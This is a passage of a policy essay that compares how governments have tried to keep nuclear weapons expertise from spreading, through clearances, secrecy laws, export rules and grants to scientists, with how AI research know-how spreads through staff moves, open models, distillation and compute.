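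Allison and Herzog's paper models a race between tools that help a secret programme and tools that help detect one. The tools that help the programme start at 20 on an abstract scale, and AI improves them along a smooth curve. The detection tools start at 50 and advance in jumps. Allison and Herzog say the model is not a prediction. It shows what would follow if AI replaced expertise, but does not test whether AI can replace it.

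A randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. Some of the 153 participants had AI help, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group, which is four people against five if the groups were about equal in size. With numbers this small, AI could have nearly tripled the completion rate or cut it to less than a quarter. The models dated from 2025, and later ones may do better.

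Almost everyone in both groups failed, which suggests that novices could not easily replace practical training with either kind of help in the time they had. But the trial compared AI only with the internet, so it does not show how many would have succeeded with a human instructor. A government programme would employ trained engineers, who might get more out of an AI model because they know what to ask, or less because they already know much of what it could tell them.

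Collins's five kinds of unwritten knowledge suggest where an AI model might help first. It could supply a trick that one source withheld if another had published it. It would have trouble pointing things out unless it could see the equipment, and even more trouble with habits that people learn only by working beside others.

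## Rules that bind people who hold nuclear knowledge

People who leave a job keep the skills they learned by working beside others, so a government that wants to contain those skills needs rules for people as well as for buildings. The United States investigates people before it lets them see nuclear secrets, punishes those who pass the secrets on, and requires permission before an American helps certain foreign nuclear programmes. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States also helped pay former Soviet weapons scientists to stay where they were.

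### Clearances and the duty of secrecy

American law classes nuclear secrets as Restricted Data. Congress created this category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which carried the Manhattan Project's rigid controls into peacetime, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. The definition in the 1954 Act, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* reproduces, covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. It also covers the production of special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, and its use to produce energy. The definition excludes only information that officials have declassified.

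A clearance controls who may learn Restricted Data. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a contractor must agree in writing not to give anyone access until federal investigators have reported on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and officials have decided that access would not endanger national security. If the investigators find reason to doubt the person's loyalty, the FBI takes over. In December 2025 Congress added a rule, in the U.S. Code's *Background investigations of certain personnel at Department of Energy facilities*, that requires the department to investigate everyone at a weapons laboratory or factory who works in or around a place where Restricted Data is present.

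The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, writing in Inference (2021), describes getting a clearance in 1957 for a summer job at Los Alamos. The FBI contacted his friends and neighbours. He worried about a great-aunt who was a devoted Communist sympathiser, but the agents either missed her or did not take her seriously. Nobody at Los Alamos had given him any work, so under the need-to-know rule nobody told him anything. Yet that August he joined a trip to the Nevada test site by offering to go along and paying his own air fare. There the head of the theoretical division took a plutonium core off a shelf and handed it to him. Bernstein asked no questions because he had no need to know about it, so the rule relied partly on his own restraint.

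A clearance is a judgement about a person's past, and it can be wrong. Los Alamos admitted Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union. The duty of secrecy is meant to cover what people do after they are cleared. One section of the U.S. Code applies to anyone "being or having been" a government employee, a member of the armed forces, or an employee of a contractor or licensee. The duty therefore continues after a person resigns, with no end date. The only penalty under this section is a fine of up to $12,500.

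Another section of the U.S. Code carries much heavier penalties. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help another country can go to prison for life. Someone who merely has reason to believe the data will be used that way can go to prison for up to ten years. The section applies to anyone who has the information, lawfully or not, even if they never worked for the government.

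Both offences cover information as well as papers, so a former designer who describes a weapon from memory breaks the law just as one who sells a drawing does. Facility controls cannot cover what he remembers. To enforce the law, however, the authorities have to find out about the conversation, which may take place in another country and leave no record. The law is also harder to apply to tacit knowledge. A designer who explains a principle to a foreign colleague has clearly communicated something, but if he only looks at two finished parts and picks the better one, a prosecutor would have to show which restricted information he had passed on.

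It can also be hard to tell what a person remembers from what he has worked out. In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner, who was working with a private company, applied for three patents on using lasers in fusion research. Officials told him that his work was classified, because scientists in the hydrogen bomb programme had already had the same ideas. Since their work was secret, Brueckner could argue that he had reached the ideas independently and perhaps first. He filed a dozen more applications, and the two sides eventually compromised. Anybody who leaves a secret programme and has an idea in the same field could face a similar dispute.

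### The 1960 effort to classify centrifuge work

American secrecy law did not bind engineers in West Germany or the Netherlands, where centrifuge work was unclassified. In December 1959 C. L. Marshall, the AEC's director of classification, warned that both countries would eventually be able to mass-produce uranium-235. He feared that an "unfriendly nation" such as China might get the technology on the open market. According to the National Security Archive, another AEC official pointed out that classifying American work would achieve little if the Germans left theirs open.

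Some officials thought asking the Germans for secrecy would cause more trouble than it was worth. Burr quotes a March 1960 letter in which Arthur Hartman, of the State Department's European bureau, foresaw "terrible problems". West Germany had given up the right to nuclear weapons, and secret research would make its neighbours suspicious. German companies might also think the Americans were protecting their own sales of reactor fuel. Hartman suggested an internationally controlled plant instead, or development under Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Karl Carstens, a senior West German diplomat, shared the worry about suspicion and wondered whether scientists could regulate themselves. John McCone, who chaired the AEC, expected controls to "hold the line" only "for a while" but thought they were worth trying.

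In July 1960 an American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London and got a warmer reception than it had expected. But the governments' decisions depended on one another, because West German law did not let Bonn classify information that was open in Britain or the Netherlands. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch centrifuge work, told the team that the Germans had widely published their research, including data on cascades. They had not released their technical "know-how", and he thought this might be the key to restricting the technology. The British warned that somebody might still use the published work to make weapons material, though inefficiently.

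The United States then sent its allies a guide to what they should classify, including the design and operation of cascades and of new or improved centrifuges. When officials briefed a congressional committee in August, Senator Clinton Anderson asked how secret the machine could be if the Russians already had it. Senator Albert Gore asked whether Brazil really could not copy the centrifuges it had bought. Marshall said it could not, because they were hard to make and Brazil lacked the knowledge. He hoped the Germans would "stop exporting their knowledge". Charles Sullivan of the State Department explained that the aim was to classify only further developments.

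News of the negotiations soon leaked to a trade publication, which infuriated the Germans, and in October the story reached the front pages of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. The attempt to keep the centrifuge secret had drawn worldwide attention to it. West Germany still went ahead with secrecy, confirming its decision on 13 October, and the Dutch followed early in 1961.

The understanding was unwritten. By 1965 the West German government strongly opposed an American proposal to formalise it, probably because it wanted to keep its freedom of action. Each government controlled only its own programme, and none could withdraw what the Germans had already published. The understanding also left out industrial countries such as Switzerland, which McCone thought could develop the machine if they chose. In 1967 an AEC task force supported the restrictions but could not rule out that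 a country might make "significant progress" with unclassified information. Classification also could not help once a company had let the wrong person see its secrets, as later happened with Khan.

### Permission to teach

Much of what a new nuclear programme needs is not secret. The United States controls the export of such knowledge through Part 810, regulations that implement a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* explains that they cover unclassified nuclear technology and assistance. The Code of Federal Regulations defines assistance to include "instruction, skills, training, working knowledge, consulting services". Part 810 therefore covers skill explicitly, while the secrecy sections of the Act refer to documents, models and information.

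The Secretary of Energy has approved some activities in advance for everyone but requires individual permission for others. According to eCFR's *Generally authorized activities*, Americans may help produce special nuclear material in approved countries without applying, as long as the work does not involve sensitive nuclear technology. An American engineer who wanted to work at a foreign enrichment plant would have to apply for permission first. Part 810 therefore comes closer than the secrecy laws to regulating where a person may work. Companies are also responsible for their foreign subsidiaries and contractors, to the extent they control them.

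The rules also apply inside the United States, because they restrict transfers to foreign persons wherever those people are, as the National Law Review notes. If an engineer in Ohio teaches a controlled process to a foreign colleague at the same site, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, or a "deemed export". The Commerce Department applies the same principle to dual-use technology. The Department of Energy therefore addresses its guidance to employers of foreign nationals with access to controlled nuclear technology, as well as to companies that sell abroad.

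Under Part 810, employers need no permission to teach permanent residents. They also have general approval, under certain conditions, to share technology with some foreign nationals who work lawfully at plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. These exceptions let the industry hire the people it needs, but workers who later go home keep the skills they lawfully learned.

Part 810 is also hard to enforce in its most ambitious area, the control of working knowledge. An employer can log who opened a file, but colleagues pick up such knowledge from each other every day without anyone deciding to transfer it. The rule binds only people and companies under American jurisdiction, so it would not have stopped Khan, who acquired his knowledge in the Netherlands.

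### Paying scientists to stay

Threats of punishment deter scientists much less when the government that made them has collapsed and scientists can no longer live on their salaries, as happened in Russia after 1991. PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* describes plummeting pay, little research money and few new recruits at a time when people with weapons knowledge had become free to leave for any country they chose.

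In November 1992 the European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow to give former weapons scientists peaceful work. It began operating in March 1994. The agreement came into force only provisionally because the Russian parliament had not ratified it, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. The centre paid for research projects that the scientists usually worked on without leaving their institutes. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, reported that the centre committed 119 million ecus (the forerunner of the euro) to 391 projects in its first three years.

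ISTC's *Fact Sheet* reports that over 25 years the centre engaged more than 76,000 experts at more than 800 institutes in the former Soviet Union. The ISTC later reported totals of more than $1.6 billion in funding, 4,500 projects and 80,000 grants to scientists. Before allowing for equipment and overheads, that is roughly $20,000 per grant, a small sum compared with the cost of a weapons programme.

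Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, judged the ISTC a success because it had kept thousands of weapons scientists at home doing peaceful research. The figures show how many people it paid, but not how many of them would otherwise have left. Carrigan notes that the feared exodus to hostile states never happened, although the programmes to re-employ scientists had made slow progress. Many scientists did emigrate, but to Western countries. Perhaps most weapons scientists never wanted to work for Libya or North Korea, whatever the ISTC paid.

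In 1996 the National Academies noted that most scientists with ISTC grants still worked at weapons institutes and might be spending part of their time on weapons. They warned that "one or two 'Klaus Fuchs's'" could do damage without any mass emigration, and that scientists could pass on knowledge while travelling or over the internet. They concluded that the ISTC could not by itself prevent determined espionage.

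*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* is the most direct attempt to measure the effect of the grants. For the paper, Deborah Ball, then a security analyst at Livermore, and Theodore Gerber, then a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. Roughly 20 per cent said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Western grants significantly reduced the likelihood that a scientist would consider it, but Russian grants did not.

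Saying that one would consider a job is very different from taking it, and probably hardly any of these scientists had an actual offer. But some may have hidden their willingness from people asking on behalf of foreign researchers. The difference between Western and Russian grants suggests that money was not the only factor. Western projects might also have offered contact with foreign colleagues and hope of a career. However, Western funders may have chosen scientists who were already better connected to the West and less tempted by Iran, and even careful statistical controls cannot fully rule this out.

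Vyacheslav Danilenko's case shows how an expert could work abroad while the programmes were running. In November 2011 the IAEA reported that a foreign expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, ostensibly to help make tiny industrial diamonds with explosives. A member state had told the agency that he had worked for much of his career in his country's nuclear weapons programme. The agency said it had strong indications that his work had helped Iran with explosives research relevant to a weapon. It did not name him, but the *Washington Post* and others identified him as Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist. Danilenko told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* that he was neither a nuclear physicist nor the founder of Iran's nuclear programme.

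His denial does not settle the matter, because the agency's claim was about explosives, not nuclear physics. But the agency did not prove that he knew what Iran might do with his advice. Making diamonds with explosives is a real civilian business, and a scientist who went abroad to do it could believe, or claim, that he had left weapons work behind. The ISTC encouraged former weapons scientists to find civilian uses for their skills, so a civilian job abroad might not have looked like a warning sign.

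The centre also depended on its host, Russia, which had signalled by the early 2010s that it would withdraw. *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*, published by WMD Junction, linked the withdrawal to the declining political influence of Russian scientists. The ISTC moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, in July 2015.

### Watching where people train

Carrigan argues that the programmes focused on the wrong risk. Successful weapons programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work, she writes, but often sent their first generation of scientists abroad to learn and then brought them home. Governments had worried about scientists leaving Russia and paid little attention to foreigners coming there to train. As recently as 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

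Her main example is South Africa, which had scientists with a good grasp of theory in the 1950s but nobody who had run a nuclear programme. In the early 1960s it sent students overseas, some of them under Atoms for Peace, an American scheme to share civil nuclear technology. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and at least one of them, J. W. de Villiers, later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. Most of their training covered peaceful technology. South Africa later built nuclear weapons and dismantled them in the early 1990s.

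Parrish and Robinson (2000) had already described this problem as "brain drain through training". They cite the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg, where the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students in July 1998 on national security grounds.

Carrigan's rule about foreigners is too strong. The Manhattan Project relied on British and émigré scientists, the Soviet Union used captured Germans, and Chinese technicians helped Pakistan with enrichment. Her pattern is also of limited use as a warning, because she found it by examining countries that built weapons or made progress towards them. Many countries sent physicists abroad in the 1950s and 1960s and never tried to build a bomb, so an inspector who knew only that a country's engineers were training in Germany would learn very little about its intentions.

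Her proposals were fairly modest. She wanted governments to pay closer attention to expertise, bring more states into export controls that also cover knowledge, and tell the IAEA more about who was going where to work or train. She didn't propose a ban on foreign students.

Ahmad Shariati, a physicist at Alzahra University in Tehran, took Carrigan's argument further. In *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"* (2008), he asks where such controls would stop, since chemistry, biology and even number theory also have dangerous uses. He adds that the line between tacit and explicit knowledge is not permanent. Carrigan had made a tacit lesson explicit by explaining in print that Iran's technicians needed to wear gloves to assemble centrifuges. Anyone who wanted to contain such lessons would therefore have to control books, journals and conferences as well as training, under what he calls a "Knowledge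 Nonproliferation Treaty". He argues that this would divide humanity into people who have the knowledge and people whom the first group must prevent from getting it, which he calls "a variant of apartheid".

Shariati's other objection is practical. He separates the probability that a country knows how to build a bomb by a given date from the probabilities that it has one and that it uses one. Easier access to foreign universities raises the first probability, but it also rises with time, because science advances worldwide and scientists can work things out for themselves, as the Iranians did with the gloves. The other two depend heavily on regional tension. He concludes that governments should work on reducing tension, and that restricting knowledge might make a country more hostile and so more likely to have a bomb and use it.

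His strongest evidence is South Africa, which gave up its weapons after its conflicts eased, but this is only one case. He also says little about delay. Even if K eventually approaches 1, a country that reaches that point fifteen years later may have a different government by then. The argument works best for skills that many countries can already develop alone, such as building a basic centrifuge, and less well for skills that still require a teacher.

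The division he fears already exists in a milder form. The Atomic Energy Act separates people who may receive Restricted Data from everyone else, and Part 810 treats foreign engineers differently depending on their passports. Carrigan's reporting scheme would make this division more visible, and students from suspected countries would probably bear most of the burden.

### Documents, disclosure and jobs

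The rules differ in what they control, and several control more than one thing.

| Instrument | Documents | Disclosure by people | Where a person works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances | Limit who may read them | No direct effect | Control entry to secret work, but not the next job |
| Secrecy duties under the Atomic Energy Act | Forbid passing them on | Forbid it for life, even from memory | No effect |
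| The 1960 understanding on centrifuges | Made new designs and data secret in four countries | Relied on each country's own secrecy rules | No effect |
| Part 810 and deemed exports | Control unclassified technology | Require permission for some teaching and advice | Require permission for some work in foreign nuclear programmes |
| ISTC grants | No effect | No direct effect | Pay people to stay, but cannot make them |

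Most of the compulsory rules control what people may read or tell others. After people leave their jobs, the main limit on where they can work is Part 810, which concerns foreign nuclear programmes and allows many activities without an application. A retired American weapons designer may move to another country, provided he never answers its government's questions about his weapons work.

The Soviet Union controlled where Zippe lived and worked, and it delayed his return home so that his knowledge would go out of date. Private employers can impose a much weaker delay through non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from joining a rival for a set time. The nuclear secrecy laws instead leave people free to change jobs but forbid them to share what they know.

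## What AI researchers take with them when they change employer

AI researchers change employers often, and most of what they know is not classified the way weapons design is. They have three kinds of knowledge. Published ideas are available to anyone in papers, public code and released models. Unpublished methods, such as which mixture of training data worked best, are company secrets that an employee could explain in a conversation. Practised skill is the ability to run a large training project, including working out why a run has gone wrong and choosing which small experiments are worth repeating with far more compute.

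### What one person can carry

Published ideas spread without anybody changing jobs, but companies have become less willing to publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers. DeepMind said it remained committed to publication, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). While an embargo lasts, a rival has more to gain from hiring somebody who knows the method.

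It is hard to say how much more researchers at AI companies know than outsiders do. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck guesses that the private information inside a frontier company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He says company staff he has asked gave a similar median answer, though he would like someone to do a proper survey. But he already hears a lot of industry gossip, and he was asking what would help him make AI safer. Unpublished methods could be more useful to a rival with the chips to use them.

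The secrets Buck lists did not stay secret. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws help a developer divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training data. OpenAI was at first secretive about reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on a model's written reasoning. Buck also thinks that OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on long tasks would not be enough for huge gains. Companies have little reason to publish a negative result like this, and a new employee can pass it on in one sentence.

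AI researchers who change employers know how their past experiments turned out, which could save the new employer a great deal of money. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A new hire who knows the results can spare the employer some of those experiments, although the employer still needs enough compute to use the results.

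Practised skill is harder to move because much of it belongs to a group. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, draws on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier companies. It advises teams to expect some runs to fail and not to overreact. Technical leads sometimes have to manage what the field calls a "yolo run", a gamble on a decision that experiments do not yet support. Somebody also has to combine the improvements from many groups into one model, and adding staff does not seem to speed up the final choices about its architecture and data.

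The article's example is Tülu 3, a project at the non-profit institute Ai2 to improve models that Meta had already trained. More than 20 authors worked on it from mid-July to 21 November 2024. They evaluated about 1,000 model versions, including some from competitors, and kept 100 to 600 GPUs (specialised AI chips) busy throughout. They ran about 80 per cent of the experiments on the smallest model because the results usually carried over to the larger ones. The article estimates that two to four focused engineers could now apply the same approach. Part of what the team learned had become explicit knowledge that a few people outside the team could follow.

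One experienced lead could bring a new employer the judgement gained on such a project, but not the colleagues, data or software. A team that left together would keep more of the skill but would still have to rebuild its tools. Tülu 3 was small compared with a frontier project and covered only the last stages of training, so a frontier company's skill probably depends even more on the group.

Researchers stress how hard their knowledge is to copy. Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from June 2025, in which one researcher described it as "tribal knowledge" that is almost impossible to replicate. Researchers have reason to say so during a hiring boom, just as weapons designers had reason to stress their judgement. The same report describes rivals who had lived in the same group houses in San Francisco and discussed papers there, so some knowledge evidently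 passes between companies without anybody resigning.

### How often researchers move

The best figures on staff movement come from firms that collect online career profiles and other public records. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, calculated the share of recruits who were still at their company after two years, but SignalFire (2026) did not update these figures. For Nolan's article in *Fortune*, the British company Zeki Data analysed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, and compared how many people the companies hired with how many they lost.

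| Company | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | People hired for each one who left (Zeki Data) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

The two columns cover different people. SignalFire counted employees generally, while Zeki excluded managers, interns and non-technical staff. A fast-growing company will also have a high ratio of hires to departures even if many people leave. Zeki found that the number of researchers and engineers grew by about 152 per cent a year at Anthropic and 97 per cent at OpenAI. If those rates held in 2025, Anthropic lost roughly 7 people that year for every 100 it had at the start, and OpenAI roughly 21. SignalFire's retention rates imply yearly losses of about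 11 and 18 per cent, close enough to give some confidence in both sets of figures.

If 100 people at OpenAI knew a secret, about 20 of them would probably leave within a year. Many leavers go to direct rivals. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

Fortune (2025), citing SignalFire's data, reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one. The ratios were this high partly because Anthropic had few people to lose and was hiring many. Google is the most common source of recruits for both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers.

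Researchers also return to companies they have left. Lilian Weng left OpenAI, co-founded a rival, Thinking Machines Lab, and announced in July 2026 that she was leaving it. Days later The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) recounts. A returning researcher can tell the company what its rival tried. They may also restore some of the skill the company lost, although Axios adds that departures interrupt projects and that research depends on teams staying together for long periods.

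None of these counts measures how much knowledge travelled. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* by asking whether a company's place in the flow of workers affects its value. They used about 535 million employment records to map workers' moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. A company that moved one standard deviation towards the centre of the AI network had a market value about 2.3 per cent higher the next year, after allowing for the number of AI workers it employed.

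Li and colleagues suggest that recruits bring know-how from the places they have worked. But investors may value a company for the same reasons recruits want to join it. The study also identified AI jobs by keywords in titles and descriptions, so most of these workers had probably never trained a frontier model. The study does show that hiring advantages can be temporary. In the United States, 72.6 per cent of the companies at the centre of the AI network stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 per cent in the network for other jobs.

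### Teams that left to build a rival

Several groups have left a frontier company together, which should preserve more practised skill than one person's move. The best-known example is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Several of them had worked on GPT-3, then the most prominent large language model. Anthropic released its model, Claude, in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Two years had therefore been enough to produce a serious competitor, though not to overtake OpenAI. Anthropic had raised about $700 million in its first two funding rounds by then, and it did not publish how much compute the first Claude took.

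Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and brought about 20 former OpenAI employees with her. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* reports that the company raised $2 billion by the middle of that year. By early 2026 it had launched one product, Tinker, a tool for adjusting existing language models. By then one co-founder had returned to Meta, and another had left for OpenAI along with the company's chief technology officer. Axios counts Lilian Weng as the fourth co-founder to leave within a year.

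Thinking Machines released Tinker eight months after its founding, much sooner than Anthropic released Claude. The dates do not show which team was more skilled, because Tinker is a different kind of product and frontier models had become much more expensive to train since 2021. A team's collective skill lasts only while the team stays together, and Thinking Machines lost several of its leaders before it had released a rival to OpenAI's best models.

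Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, launched Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and raised $1 billion within a year. Verdict notes that the company had still not released a product. It had said from the start that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, so the lack of a release is weak evidence of what Sutskever's team can do. Its co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta in June 2025, after Meta failed to buy the company.

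Meta tried to assemble a team by hiring people one at a time. In the summer of 2025 it brought in Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale, and began offering what Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* calls "nine-figure deals". According to OODA Loop, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match them because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues who had received no offer. Several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

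Meta released Muse Spark, its first model under Wang, in April 2026, about ten months after he joined. That was quick, but Meta already had large data centres, a staff of AI researchers and earlier models to build on. No one outside the company can say how much sooner the model arrived because of the recruits, or whether spending the same money on chips would have helped as much.

Parts of teams move too. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, left for Anthropic. Two colleagues from the AlphaFold project soon followed. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper had left DeepMind, but they did not all go to one place. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, says that people who start companies often take friends along.

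### What spreads without anybody moving

DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised the industry in January 2025. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, traced the careers of 356 people credited on the company's seven main papers. It found affiliations for 271 of them, of whom 145 had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of them now work in China.

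An affiliation in the United States may mean only a year at a university. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, an earlier study by Zegart and Johnston of DeepSeek's first five papers, found that 24 per cent of the contributors had American ties, and that 63 per cent of those had spent just one year in the country. A visit that short might teach someone how a good laboratory works, but it probably would not show them how OpenAI trains its models.

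The updated study concludes that China now produces leading AI researchers who never pass through the United States. This is probably right about many of DeepSeek's staff, but the company's most important contributors seem less isolated from research abroad. Only ten of the 31 people credited on all seven papers had always worked in China. The other 21 had experience abroad or no known record. Because the study counts authors, it cannot show whose ideas or judgement mattered most.

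The spread of reasoning models allows a rough comparison between staff movement and other channels. OpenAI had the method by November 2023, by Buck's account, and kept it secret until it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. No rival released a comparable model in those ten months, although Sutskever and others left OpenAI during the period. Yet DeepSeek's R1 came out only four months after o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used to train o1, though it calls its figure for o1 speculative.

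OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 showed every competitor that the method worked. Epoch AI compares this to the first four-minute mile, after which other runners knew it was possible. The British atomic test of 1952 had a similar effect on French opinion. But DeepSeek had already developed and published its own reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, which it later used for R1. Its engineers may have been close to the same discovery, and gossip or former OpenAI staff may have helped other companies more than anyone has admitted.

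Similarly, Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, catch up with closed models quickly, which also suggests that most spread does not depend on people changing jobs. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and about 7 points, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

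Four months is a short time for a researcher to carry a method to a new employer. The researcher would have to resign, start the new job and teach new colleagues, and Epoch AI estimates that the training run alone might then take three months. Most open developers must therefore have already been working on similar methods, or have learned of them some faster way. People who moved a year or two earlier may still have given them the skill to catch up so quickly.

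However, test scores may overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can train a model to do well on particular benchmarks. The gap may also have changed since May. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) called the summer a breakout period for open models and said that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding tasks as the models behind Anthropic's growth.

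Open developers can also learn from the closed models themselves. In distillation, a developer collects the answers of a stronger model and trains its own on them. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI thinks distillation could cut the compute needed to get close to the frontier severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Buck points out that it also makes the four-month lag a misleading measure of know-how, because a company that trains on a rival's outputs can have a good model and still be much further behind in its methods.

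Compute may matter more than any of these channels. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the benchmark scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 with the compute used to train them. They attributed 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to compute. Across all the models, lasting differences between developers explained 14 to 18 per cent of the variation in performance. Some developers of smaller models needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same performance.

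If these results are right, a departing researcher could help most at a company that wants a small, cheap model, and could do little for one that wants to reach the frontier without the necessary chips. But the differences between developers reflect datasets and help from stronger models as well as human skill. DeepSeek, famous for efficient training, was only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers by this measure, while Microsoft was 60.5 times as efficient. This suggests that the measure captures something other than what people in the field call skill.

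The regression may also overstate the effect of compute by including some of the effect of staff skill. Companies do not usually release a model after an expensive failed run, so the data mostly cover teams that knew how to use the compute they had. Nobody has compared these teams with an unskilled team given the same number of chips. Models from the same developer could also differ more than fortyfold in how well they used compute, so training one efficient model does not guarantee that the next will be efficient.

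Software has replaced some practised skill, as packaged devices did in other fields. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied how models like GPT-3 spread. Many of the projects in its case studies used Megatron-LM, Nvidia's published code for training large models, which probably let them manage with fewer experts. But an engineer at EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, found the code frustrating and slow to extend.

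All these channels operate at once, so neither DeepSeek's staff records nor the open-model lag can isolate the effect of staff mobility. To do that, researchers would have to trace an unpublished method and show that companies that hired people who knew it acquired it sooner than similar companies that didn't. This is difficult because companies are secretive, and those with something to hide have no reason to share the evidence.

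Travel restrictions may provide some evidence of whether tacit knowledge moves with researchers. The United States and China have made it harder for researchers to move between them, through visa limits, security reviews and scrutiny of travel. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, a researcher at the Singapore institute RSIS, who expects top researchers to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," he said. If he is right, Chinese companies should fall further behind in running large projects than in methods they can read about. But China's growing chip shortage would produce the same pattern, so even this evidence would be hard to interpret.

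### When an AI system holds the skill

AI systems now do part of the work that gives researchers their skill. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic says code merged per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024.

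These are Anthropic's own figures about a product it sells, and the amount of code is a poor measure of its value. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that output had risen about fourfold, half the increase in code.

Writing code is only part of research. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic says that Claude can run a well-specified experiment but still falls well short in "research taste", the judgement of which problems are worth solving.

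If this division of labour holds, much of the engineering skill moves into the model while judgement stays with people. Skill held in model weights can be transferred without the usual difficulties of tacit knowledge. Zippe had to come to Virginia in person to make his centrifuge work, and the physicists in Glasgow needed a visitor from Moscow. Somebody who copies a weights file gets whatever the model can do without a teacher, and can run as many copies as their chips allow. Facility controls matter more for this kind of skill, because a company can guard a file but not an employee's memory.

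Companies also sell access to such models. A small laboratory that pays for a coding agent gets some of the engineering ability it once would have had to hire. However, the seller chooses what to offer and can withdraw it, while an employer cannot take back the skill of someone who has left.

A researcher who leaves a company where AI did most of the engineering may know less about the details than people who left earlier, but would still know which problems the company had chosen, which approaches had failed and why. That knowledge is quicker to explain than the engineering, so such a person could still be worth hiring. Axios reports that some researchers expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI takes over more of the work, and this may be one reason so many have moved while their skills are still scarce.

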